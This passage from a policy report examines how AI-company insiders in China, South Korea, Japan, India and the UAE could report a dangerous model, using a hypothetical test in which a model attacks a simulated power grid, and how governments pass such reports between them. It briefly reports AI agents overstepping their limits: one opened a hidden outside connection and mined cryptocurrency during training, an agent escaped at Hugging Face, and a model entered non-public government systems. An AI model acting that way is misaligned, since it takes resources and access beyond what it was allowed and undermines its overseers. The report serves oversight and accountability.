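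Li had not used an official channel or accused his employer of anything, so we can't infer from his case how regulators treat insiders who write to them. But the police called his warning false when nobody yet knew how serious the outbreak was. A warning about an AI model would usually come at a similar stage, before anyone could prove the danger was real.

On 6 July 2025 someone who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models anonymously posted a long account on GitHub, an American code-sharing platform. It alleged that a team at Huawei had taken other companies' models, trained them further and presented them as its own. A group called HonestAGI had already posted an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived one of the Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this on 5 July and said that it had complied with open-source licences. Nobody has publicly confirmed who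 wrote the GitHub account, and outsiders could not check most of what it described.

The allegation would have fitted the 2023 measures better than the grid test does. Article 7 requires companies to use foundation models from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property, though building on an open model is lawful if the company follows the licence. It is not known whether the writer also told a regulator. The account shows that someone who knows a Chinese laboratory well, or can pass for such a person, can still reach a large audience anonymously. An anonymous post about the grid test would also reach foreign officials, but they could not question its author.

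### Sending a report abroad

If the colleague uses the AI Office's anonymous tool instead, several Chinese laws could apply, and their wording gives prosecutors wide discretion.

The closest fit is Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021. Under it, anyone who illegally provides commercial secrets to a foreign organisation or person faces up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. The article doesn't require the recipient to be a competitor or the company to lose money. A set of draft rules, *商业秘密保护规定（征求意见稿）* (2020), includes research records, experimental data and source code in its examples of commercial secrets. The logs of the grid test would almost certainly qualify. The draft also contains an exception for employees who have to reveal a secret to protect public safety or expose a crime, but the exception appears to have been meant for reports to Chinese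 authorities.

Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The law doesn't define such a body, but Chinese officials could well consider the AI Office one because it can investigate companies and prepare fines. The UK's AI Security Institute has no such powers and might fall outside the ban. The ban might also not cover a copy of the logs that the company kept only in Singapore. The law defines data as recorded information, so a telephone call in which the colleague described the test from memory might be allowed too.

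State secrets are less likely to be involved, but the penalties are much heavier. The State Secrets Law covers science and technology, but a matter becomes a state secret only through a formal decision. A commercial laboratory's records would not normally have gone through that process unless the model was built for the armed forces or a government ministry. The Criminal Law also forbids passing "intelligence" to foreigners, which China's highest court has interpreted as unpublished information that concerns national security or interests. Evidence that a model can shut down a power grid could plausibly count as intelligence even if nobody had classified it. The usual sentence is five to ten years, but serious cases can bring life imprisonment, and the law allows the death penalty in the gravest.

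China's Anti-Espionage Law, broadened in 2023, covers handing over documents and data related to national security and interests in cooperation with a foreign organisation, even one that is not a spy agency. If a European official replied through the anonymous tool and asked for more files, a prosecutor could present the exchange as such cooperation.

This account of how these laws would apply to a safety report is inferred from their wording. No Chinese AI employee is publicly known to have been prosecuted for warning a foreign regulator about a dangerous model. This is probably because hardly anyone has tried, or because nobody has found out, though it may mean that the authorities would tolerate such a warning.

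The colleague's main protection is therefore that the AI Office keeps his identity secret. If his identity became known, a European or American court could do little for him, as Liu found after Siemens dismissed him. Some people in China still take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, receives tips from there.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of those whose export is banned or requires permission. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on especially sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China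 Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry's revision is routine and not directed at any country.

The controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreign customers use it through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Hangzhou company might therefore need permission to run its model in Singapore, but not to let a bank in Frankfurt send it questions. The list is still a draft, but a separate duty to register some transfers in advance has applied since the day the ministries published it, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

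It is unclear whether the controls would cover technical documents that the colleague attached to a report. China's regulations on technology exports define an export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Sending evidence to a regulator is not ordinarily any of these, so the list probably would not apply. But a separate statute, the Export Control Law, restricts technology with military uses, and it covers any transfer of that technology abroad and any sharing of it by Chinese citizens with foreigners. If China moved some AI technologies to the list under that law, the colleague could no longer argue that sending documents about them to a regulator is not an export.

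The colleague's legal risk also depends on what he attaches. A description of what the model did to the simulated city reveals very little about how to build the model, but the training code or the weights would give away the technology itself. The AI Office doesn't need either to ask the company about the test. By leaving them out, he could avoid most of the risk under the export rules, though not under the rules on commercial secrets.

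The draft might still discourage reporting by people who have read only the headlines. An employee who hears that the government now restricts exports of AI technology may not check whether the restriction covers an email to Brussels.

### Travel and staff in foreign offices

Meeting a foreign official in person may be harder than writing to one. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. Soon afterwards *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people such limits affect now. Chinese law gives officials some basis for these limits. People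 whose work gives them access to state secrets need approval to leave the country, and the Anti-Espionage Law allows exit bans for citizens who might endanger national security abroad.

These limits affect informal conversations as well as secret meetings. At a conference in Europe, a researcher can mention a worrying result to someone from another laboratory without filing a report. If researchers stay at home, foreigners miss many such conversations.

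Staff in a Chinese company's foreign offices are in a better position, because local law usually protects their jobs. An engineer in London can rely on UK whistleblowing law, and a colleague in Munich can rely on EU rules. But China's Criminal Law also applies to Chinese citizens abroad. If the engineer is a Chinese citizen, a British tribunal could award her compensation for losing her job, but it could not stop Chinese police from questioning her when she next visited China. A British citizen in the same office would have much less to fear as long as she stayed out of China.

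The engineer also has to consider the colleague who showed her the logs. Sharing them with her was probably lawful if their work required it, since she works for the company. If he sent them because he wanted her to pass them on, prosecutors could treat him as having supplied them to a foreign authority through her. When the company learns that the AI Office knows about the grid test, it will try to find out who had access to the logs. British law might protect the engineer but not her colleague, so she should ask the AI Office not to use any detail that only he could have known.

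### Published papers and open weights

Outsiders don't depend entirely on such reports, because several Chinese developers publish more of their technology than their American rivals do. The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepSeek releases its models' weights and some intermediate versions from training. It describes Alibaba's Qwen models as among the most widely used open-weight models in the world. If the Hangzhou company published its model's weights, researchers in London could test the model in their own simulated city without a leak from China.

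Chinese researchers also report some accidents themselves. *Let It Flow*, a technical report posted at the end of 2025 by a team linked to Alibaba, describes an AI agent that, during training and without any instruction to do so, opened a hidden connection to an outside server and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The team learned of this when the company's firewall raised alarms. The incident became public because the researchers chose to include it in the paper. It resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the following summer.

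The colleague might be able to do the same. In a paper on testing agents in simulated infrastructure, he could describe the grid test in general terms and warn other laboratories about it. If his managers approved the paper, he would reach readers abroad without revealing a commercial secret. The October draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne. But these managers have already told the team in London to keep quiet about the test, and outsiders can't learn anything from published weights about a stronger model that the company keeps for itself.

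## Developers in South Korea, Japan, India and the Gulf

People who work for AI developers elsewhere in Asia can also lack a safe way to report a dangerous model, but usually for different reasons from those in China. Suppose testers in Seoul, Tokyo, Bengaluru and Abu Dhabi each ran the grid test on a local company's model, got the same result as in Hangzhou, and were also ordered to keep quiet. South Korea and Japan have detailed whistleblower laws, but these may not cover such a report. India's government has never brought its whistleblower law into force. In the United Arab Emirates, the tester's protection depends partly on where in the country the employer is registered.

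### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and Kakao its dominant messaging app, and both develop their own AI models. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers both companies. The ministry can investigate after a report or complaint and order a company to stop a violation, according to the legal publisher Chambers. Its officials can also inspect premises and demand documents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains. On paper, a tester at Naver could therefore report to the same office that can act on the report.

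The act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this may reach further than the EU's AI Act, because it might cover a foreign company that hasn't put its system on the Korean market. The provision is much like the effects doctrine in Korea's competition law. The act exempts systems that serve only national defence or security.

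Foreign developers with no office in Korea must appoint a representative there if they meet any one of three thresholds. The US International Trade Administration gives these as total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year. Officials would then have someone in the country to contact, which they lacked when they first wrote to DeepSeek. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists the representative's duties as submitting safety results, asking the ministry whether a product counts as "high-impact", and supporting the required safety measures. The EU also requires representatives to resign and alert the regulator if the client breaks the law, but the Korean duties don't include this.

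The grid test is harder to fit into the act. Developers have to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and send the ministry the results, only if the system meets three conditions. Training must have taken at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold much like the one in California's SB 53, and the system must use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of broad, significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. When Park (2026) examined the act in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, no Korean model had reached the threshold, though a few American ones probably had. The danger reported by the tester at Naver would therefore probably not be a breach of the act. The engineer in London might have a better case in Seoul if her employer in Hangzhou had trained a large enough model and had Korean users.

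Separate duties apply to high-impact systems of any size, including AI used to supply energy. But the ministry's guidelines limit the energy category to fully automated electricity supply. A general-purpose model that attacks a simulated grid doesn't supply electricity, so it wouldn't fall into that category. According to Park, the ministry has said that few current uses qualify as high-impact, apart from cars that can drive themselves without a human ready to take over.

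The maximum fine for a breach is only 30 million won, about $20,000. A company that breaches the safety duty can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to fix the breach. The order could matter much more than the fine, because ignoring it would be awkward for a company that wants to keep its Korean customers. But the ministry is unlikely to issue one for now, because it has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that draft rules from September 2025 would also have let officials skip an investigation if they considered a complaint "unjust".

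Korean legislators have noticed some of these gaps. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the act. Ahn (안, 2026) describes the bills in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the government designate and supervise models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. The first might well cover the tester's model, depending on the government's criteria for designation.

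### Korea's list of statutes

The ministry cannot reinstate the tester. The AI Basic Act has no article on people who report breaches, judging by the headings in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation (2026). The tester would have to rely on the Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act of 2011, which is meant to protect reports about matters such as health, safety, the environment and fair competition, but only if they concern breaches of statutes on an official list.

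Korea's whistleblower protection relies on a list of statutes, while British law lists kinds of wrongdoing, including danger to health or safety. A list of statutes is easier to apply, but someone has to update it whenever a new danger appears. Korea's list grew from 180 statutes in 2011 to 471 by 2023, according to a commentary by the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission (2023), which administers the protection. A single amendment in 2020 took the number from 284 to 467. Moon, in *'n번방' Public Reporting Enabled*, connects this amendment with the "Nth Room" scandal, in which people had shared videos of sexual exploitation in online chat rooms. American whistleblower laws also followed scandals.

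It is unclear whether the AI Basic Act is now on the list, since legislators passed it after the 471 laws were counted. If it is, a Kakao employee who reports that the company failed to label AI-generated videos should be protected. The Naver tester might still gain nothing, because hiding the grid test probably doesn't breach the act. The tester would do better to look for a breach of an older law. For example, if Naver had advertised the model as safe for power companies, the advertisement might break one of the listed consumer laws.

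A protected reporter also has to deal with two authorities, because the report goes to investigators or a ministry while the application for protection goes to the commission. Jeong (정, 2026) reports in *복기왕 국회의원, 공익신고 뒤 ‘혼자 버티는 구조’ 바꾼다* that researchers at the National Assembly have criticised this arrangement, partly because people fear that dealing with several agencies will expose them. In February 2026 the legislator Bok Ki-wang proposed linking the two procedures automatically.

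The commission has also struggled with the number of applications. Kim (김, 2026) reports in *부패·공익신고자 신변보호 요청, 최근 9개월간 108건* that the commission received 639 protection cases in 2025, up from 169 in 2021. It has 90 days to decide a case, but missed that limit 106 times in 2025. Its slowest case took 942 days, and an AI company would probably have replaced the model in question several times by then.

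### A dangerous test in Tokyo that breaks no listed law

Japan also uses a list to determine which reports are protected. Amendments to its Whistleblower Protection Act of 2004 were due to make that protection much stronger on 1 December 2026. Until then, a retaliatory dismissal could be void, but the employer could not be punished. Under the amendments, people responsible for dismissing or disciplining someone because of a protected report can face imprisonment or a fine of 300,000 yen (about $2,000), and their company a fine of up to 30 million yen, according to DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations*. The amended law also presumes that a dismissal within a year of the report was retaliation.

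The amendments also forbid companies from obstructing a report or trying to identify the reporter without good reason. They extend protection to freelancers, as Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) notes, so a contract tester could qualify. An employee's signed promise not to contact the authorities would be void to the extent that it prevented a lawful report.

Suppose a tester at Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up co-founded by former Google researchers, gets the grid result. The tester's first problem is that Japan's whistleblower protection law covers only conduct that can lead to a criminal penalty or a fine under roughly 490 listed statutes, according to *Japanese whistleblower protection law adds criminal penalties* from WeMoral, a company that sells reporting software. The question is therefore whether anyone at Sakana has done something punishable under those statutes.

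The tester probably can't rely on Japan's ban on hacking, because the model broke into a simulated network that the company owned. The break-in cut off no one's power and damaged no one's property. The managers kept the result quiet, but that isn't a crime unless some other rule required them to disclose it.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no such rule with a penalty attached. Park describes it as "soft law" that relies on government guidance and cooperation. The bill has chapters on general principles, basic policies, a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters in the cabinet, but none on penalties. Even if Japanese ministers added the act to the list, the tester would still have no protection, because nobody can commit a crime or incur a fine under it. Korea doesn't have this difficulty.

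The tester could then check the older statutes on the list, which include Japan's criminal code and its securities and privacy laws. If the company had sold shares by telling investors that the model could not attack infrastructure, the test log might be evidence of a securities offence. If it had unlawfully trained the model on hospital records, the privacy law might apply. In both cases the tester would be protected for reporting the lie or the misuse of records, and could mention the danger while doing so. If the managers had only told everyone to keep quiet, the tester would have no listed offence to report.

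So the new rules might not help the tester. The company could dismiss the tester the next day without facing the presumption of retaliation or a criminal fine. Under employment law, Japanese courts can still void any dismissal that lacks reasonable grounds, and they might well find that warning about a blackout does not justify dismissal. But the tester would have to sue without the amended act's advantages. A freelancer would be worse off, because only employees have that protection against unfair dismissal.

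Officials who learned of the test could ask Sakana AI about it and offer advice, which the company might follow if it values its relations with the government. They could not use the AI Promotion Act to fine it for refusing. Reporting to the company first may not work much better. Japanese employers with more than 300 staff must have an internal reporting system, and the Consumer Affairs Agency revised its guidelines for these systems in March 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan 2026 guidelines update for Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). Smaller companies only have to make an effort to set one up.

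Now that retaliation can be a crime, there is a decent argument for keeping the list. A manager who might go to prison over a dismissal should be able to find out in advance which reports the law protects, and "danger" is vague. Japan could limit criminal penalties to retaliation against people who report listed offences and still give ordinary compensation to those who suffer retaliation for reasonably reporting a serious danger to life. It could also require developers to record dangerous test results and fine those that don't. If that rule were on the list, the existing whistleblower law would cover the grid test without a new definition of danger.

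### India's unused whistleblower law

In 2025, India's government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model. The Parliament of India's *Whistle Blowers Protection Act, 2014* would not cover a tester there who reported the grid test, for two reasons.

The act provides for complaints that a public servant is corrupt or has wilfully misused power or discretion. If a ministry official had taken a bribe to approve Sarvam's model, the tester could have complained under the act. Government support alone does not make Sarvam's managers public servants, so the act would not cover a complaint that they hid a test.

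The act also takes effect only when the central government announces a date, and it never has. In February 2023 a minister told the upper house of parliament that the government first wanted amendments to prevent disclosures that might harm India's sovereignty, integrity or security (Rajya Sabha, 2023). ThePrint's *Changes in Whistle Blowers Protection Act not part of business* reported that in December 2024 the government said these amendments were not on parliament's agenda for that session. In July 2026 *Whistleblowing in India* (Anantam IAS, 2026), a guide for civil service candidates, still said the act had never taken effect. Even the amended act might not have helped the tester, because officials could treat evidence that a model can attack a power grid as a security matter.

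Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025* (2025) explains that section 177(9) of India's Companies Act requires listed companies to have a "vigil mechanism", an internal reporting channel with safeguards against victimisation. The securities regulator also requires them to have a whistleblower policy. An engineer who built models at a listed company such as Tata Consultancy Services could use these, but most AI start-ups are not listed. Section 177(9) also covers some unlisted companies, including those with large bank loans, so the tester at Sarvam should check whether it applies there. Even if it does, the report would go to the company, not to an outside authority.

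India has no AI regulator to receive the report. Park quotes government guidelines from November 2025 under which India will regulate uses of AI through existing laws and industry regulators, without a separate AI law for now. This may work reasonably well once someone uses a model. An electricity regulator that heard about the grid test could discourage power companies from buying the model, but it doesn't supervise the model's developer. Indian companies must report cyber incidents to the national response agency, usually within six hours, but that duty wouldn't cover the grid test.

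If the tester had evidence of a crime, they could go to the police. According to Ladoia, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Corruption 2026*, Indian states are supposed to have witness protection schemes, which whistleblowers can use. These could help someone who had been threatened, but they are a poor substitute for a rule against dismissal.

### Free zones and state-backed developers in the Emirates

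Abu Dhabi has two prominent AI developers, both backed by the state. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is part of an Abu Dhabi government research council. The other, G42, is a company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, and its investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund.

A tester's protection depends first on which company employs them and where that company is registered. The United Arab Emirates has two financial free zones, Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) and the Dubai International Financial Centre, with their own commercial laws and courts. In July 2024, ADGM introduced whistleblower rules that apply to every company registered there, not only banks. According to ADGM's *Whistleblowing* page, the rules protect people who report in good faith to specified recipients about a suspected financial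 crime or a breach of legislation that the zone's authorities administer. Under ADGM's proposed text, the recipients included the zone's registrar, financial regulator and data protection office as well as the police, and a person who made a protected report would not be liable for breaking a contract.

The Dubai zone's rules, like Korea's and Japan's, rely on a list of statutes, but the list is much shorter. The tester could report that the company had mishandled personal data or laundered money, but a dangerous model is not a financial crime or, by itself, a breach of the zone's legislation. The rules also apply only if the tester tells the right recipient, and the law firm Freshfields notes that this does not include the media.

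Outside the zones, the UAE has no general whistleblower law. People have a duty to report crimes, but they also have duties of confidentiality under the labour law and the criminal code, and HSF Kramer's *Updates to UAE whistleblowing protections* describes the difficulty of reconciling the two. The duty to report doesn't extend to conduct that is merely unethical, so it would not excuse the tester for disclosing the grid test. The labour law forbids dismissing an employee for a serious complaint to the labour ministry, provided that the complaint is true, according to Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* (2025). It is doubtful whether this covers a complaint about a model, because the labour ministry is not an obvious place to send one and few testers could prove that the danger was real.

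Dubai also has laws that protect people who report financial crime to particular agencies. But Pinsent Masons' *Whistleblowing protections in the UAE* warns that the Dubai financial crime law doesn't protect them from prosecution, for instance under the country's broad privacy laws. Registration in the Abu Dhabi zone doesn't remove that danger, because federal criminal law still applies there, according to ADGM's *Whistleblowing Framework Supplementary Guidance*.

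State backing could make it easier to act on a warning, because a government that controls a developer can stop a model without first finding a breach of the law. If a senior official at the research council believed the tester, the institute could withdraw the model the same day, whereas the European Commission would have to gather evidence and hear the company's defence. Abu Dhabi would also have a strong motive to act, since its own power grid could be at risk.

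But the tester may have no independent authority to turn to if the owner prefers to keep the result quiet. A regulator investigating G42 would be investigating a company chaired by one of the most powerful people in the country. Officials might also treat the test log as a government secret, particularly if the model was meant for public agencies. Many researchers in Abu Dhabi are foreigners whose right to live there depends on their job, unless they hold a long-term visa. Someone who loses that job may have to leave before a court can hear the claim.

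A tester who gave up on the local authorities could write to the AI Office in Brussels, which might have authority over a Falcon model if the institute offers it in Europe. But the Abu Dhabi zone's proposed text does not list the AI Office as a recipient, so even an employee in the zone would probably have no protection for writing to it. An employee outside the zone would have even less protection, and both could be prosecuted for disclosing confidential information.

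## Passing a report from one country's authorities to another's

An insider may report to officials who believe her but have no power over the developer. Suppose the engineer in London tells the UK's AI Security Institute about the grid test. The institute's staff understand the logs, but they can't make her employer in Hangzhou do anything. The AI Office in Brussels could demand documents, because the company sells the model in Europe. Police in Singapore could enter the data centre if they suspected a crime. Neither the office nor the police have heard of the test, so someone at the institute has to decide whether to tell them, and how much.

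### Legal assistance, agreements and phone calls

Governments get evidence for criminal cases from each other through mutual legal assistance. A British prosecutor who wanted the logs would describe the suspected offence and the records needed in a request, which the Home Office would normally send to Singapore's Attorney-General. Lawyers there would check it against local law and, if necessary, ask a court for an order. The process is slow. In 2013, a review group that President Obama appointed found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. Countries also commonly refuse to search premises unless the conduct would be a crime in both places, and hiding a test result probably isn't a crime in either Britain or Singapore.

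The route is more useful after an escape like the one at Hugging Face, because breaking into someone else's computers is a crime almost everywhere. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose parties include the United States, Britain and most EU countries but not China, requires each party to keep a contact point available day and night. Its Article 26 lets a government send another government information from its own investigations without being asked, on condition that the recipient keeps it confidential. Officials would want to handle an insider's tip in much the same way, but the convention covers only criminal matters.

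Regulators can make their own agreements to share information. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with a regulator outside the Union if the two have signed an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Britain has no AI regulator to sign one, and the AI Security Institute might not count as a regulator.

That leaves informal contact. Someone at the institute can phone someone at the AI Office and describe the problem in ten minutes. The person in Brussels doesn't have to follow it up, but a lead may be enough, because the office can then use its own powers to ask the company for the documents. However, a phone call leaves little trace, so the engineer may never learn who knows about her report or what they promised to keep secret.

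Under Article 11 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive, an authority that receives a report outside its competence must send it securely to the right authority within a reasonable time and tell the person who made it. A data protection office in Hamburg therefore could not simply delete the engineer's email. But the directive does not require anyone in Hamburg to send the email to an authority in London, and it no longer applies in the UK.

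### What officials may reveal about the source

Article 16 of the directive forbids authorities to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone except the staff authorised to handle the report, unless the reporter explicitly agrees. The ban also covers any other detail that could identify the reporter.

Officials can still pass on the substance. They could tell their counterparts in Singapore that a particular company had let a model attack a simulated power grid, and leave out the engineer's screenshots, her job and her wording. If even the date of the run might identify her, officials would need her consent to mention it.

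An exception applies where EU or national law requires disclosure for an investigation or a court case, for instance so that an accused person can mount a defence. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and officials must normally warn the reporter first and explain their reasons in writing. A letter from a foreign regulator would not by itself create such a requirement. Article 16 also limits the use of trade secrets to what proper follow-up requires, which is a reason to send a foreign government a description of the logs rather than the logs themselves.

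American law is more permissive. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the SEC give foreign securities regulators and police information that could identify an informant, without the informant's consent, if they give assurances of confidentiality that the SEC considers appropriate. Britain's whistleblowing law imposes no duty of confidentiality on the bodies that receive reports, so the engineer would have to rely on data protection law and each body's own policy.

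She would be wise to say in her first message which authorities may learn her name and which should not receive even a summary. British officials might think it sensible to ask China's internet regulator about the test, since the regulator can inspect the headquarters in Hangzhou. But asking could prompt a search for the colleague who showed her the logs, and no one in Britain could stop it.

### How securities regulators exchange evidence

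Financial regulators have dealt with similar problems for decades, because fraudsters often keep their money in a different country from their victims. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) adopted a multilateral memorandum under which its members help one another investigate possible violations.

Suppose an SEC investigator suspects that someone in Hong Kong bought shares after seeing a stolen merger plan. The investigator writes to a named contact at Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, sets out the facts and the law at issue, and lists the bank and brokerage records needed. The Hong Kong regulator obtains the records with its own powers and sends them to the SEC, which can use them in its case but must otherwise keep them confidential. Hong Kong may refuse if the request would break its law or harm an essential national interest, but not merely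 because the trade would have been legal there. Under the memorandum, regulators should also send useful information without waiting for a request, as an official with an insider's tip would need to do.

The number of exchanges rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021, according to IOSCO. IFLR's *Best practice for IOSCO cooperation standards* reports that Hong Kong's regulator alone received 136 enforcement requests and made 104 in 2017/18. These figures cover all kinds of investigation, and nobody has published how many began with an insider's report.

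In 2017 IOSCO approved a stronger version of its original memorandum. Signatories can also obtain audit papers and telephone and internet records, and compel people to attend interviews, according to the Hong Kong regulator's page *IOSCO EMMOU*. The new version has spread more slowly than the original, which had 118 signatories when IFLR counted six for the new one. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain later joined 27 others, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*.

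A similar arrangement for AI would lack much of what makes the securities one work. Almost every country has a securities regulator that can order a bank to hand over records, and IOSCO gives full membership only to regulators that sign the agreement. If British officials asked India's government for Sarvam's test logs, no AI regulator there could demand them from the company. Banks must also keep transaction records in fairly standard forms, but a record of a dangerous test may exist only if the developer chose to keep one.

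Governments would also have less incentive to cooperate than securities regulators do. A securities regulator answers foreign requests partly because it will soon make its own. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so nearly all requests would go to those two governments, which could expect little in return and might see the requests as an attempt to learn their companies' secrets.

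Even in finance, a regulator that signs an agreement may still not cooperate. China's securities regulator joined the memorandum in 2007, but American inspectors spent more than a decade trying to see the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. They got full access only in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. An AI agreement might also need a threat to cut off a developer's access to a large market.

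An arrangement for passing reports between countries could start with the few authorities that already have real powers, such as the EU's AI Office and South Korea's science ministry. Each can demand documents from developers that sell in its market, and an insider in Seoul may know about a model sold in both markets.

### The AI institutes' network

Several governments have institutes that test advanced models, and in November 2024 ten members founded a network in San Francisco. They included the European Commission, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Their mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), describes them as "technical organisations".

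The group has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. Members later met in Seoul and produced a document on good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

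The engineer can't submit a report to the network, which has no public role in investigating companies, but the network may help her indirectly. If testers in London and Singapore have compared methods for a year, they know whom to phone, and a tester in Singapore could judge whether a simulated blackout deserved attention. Common methods would also let a second institute repeat the grid test and compare the results.

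### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a direct channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from the two governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to also cover testing methods.

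Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by 17 November the governments still had not explained who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen that week, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

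Only the two governments can use the channel. The usual model for it is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987 and still use for arms control messages. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) explains that the comparison is imperfect because in arms control each government reports on its own actions, while private companies do most advanced AI research. Some of this year's break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed therefore considers such a channel pointless unless governments also regulate the companies.

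Insiders could supply some of the information the governments lack. An employee in San Francisco who told American officials about an escaped agent might give them time to warn Beijing before Chinese engineers mistook it for an attack. The reverse case is more dangerous, because if Washington learned about the grid test from the colleague in Hangzhou and asked Beijing to explain it, the question would reveal a leak. Bessent has described a channel for each side to report on its own models, and insiders in both countries have a reason to hope it stays limited to that.

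A channel between two countries also leaves out every other country. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. An alert from the US government to the Chinese government would not have helped Australian officials.

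### Promises from Paris, Manchester and New York

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is the only one of these initiatives that mentions whistleblowers directly. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers to offering secure and confidential channels where employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A concern must have reasonable grounds but need not involve a breach of law, so the grid test should qualify. The signatories also see value in sharing news of serious incidents and "precursor signals of serious harm" among governments, among companies, and between the two. A simulated blackout is a good example of such a signal.

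The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list of the following day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian one.

An individual can't yet use anything the declaration promises. The declaration creates no office and doesn't say whether a government's channel must accept reports from abroad or pass them on. The signatories agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on alerts between governments would help. The French group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it sets no deadlines. The United States and China did not sign.

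Britain could keep its promise fairly easily by making the AI Security Institute a prescribed person and authorising it to forward reports to EU authorities with the reporter's consent.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain hopes to make this principle part of a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency. The proposal includes incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach the developers that the Paris Call missed. The proposal is addressed to governments and so far gives insiders no role.

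On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop an AI framework within a year. It would have independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). An independent body could receive reports from people in any country if the governments that write its rules allow it.

### Insiders as a check on an AI treaty

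Researchers have proposed giving insiders such a role if governments ever agree to limit AI development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or a secret data centre. It classes whistleblowers, satellite images and energy data as methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

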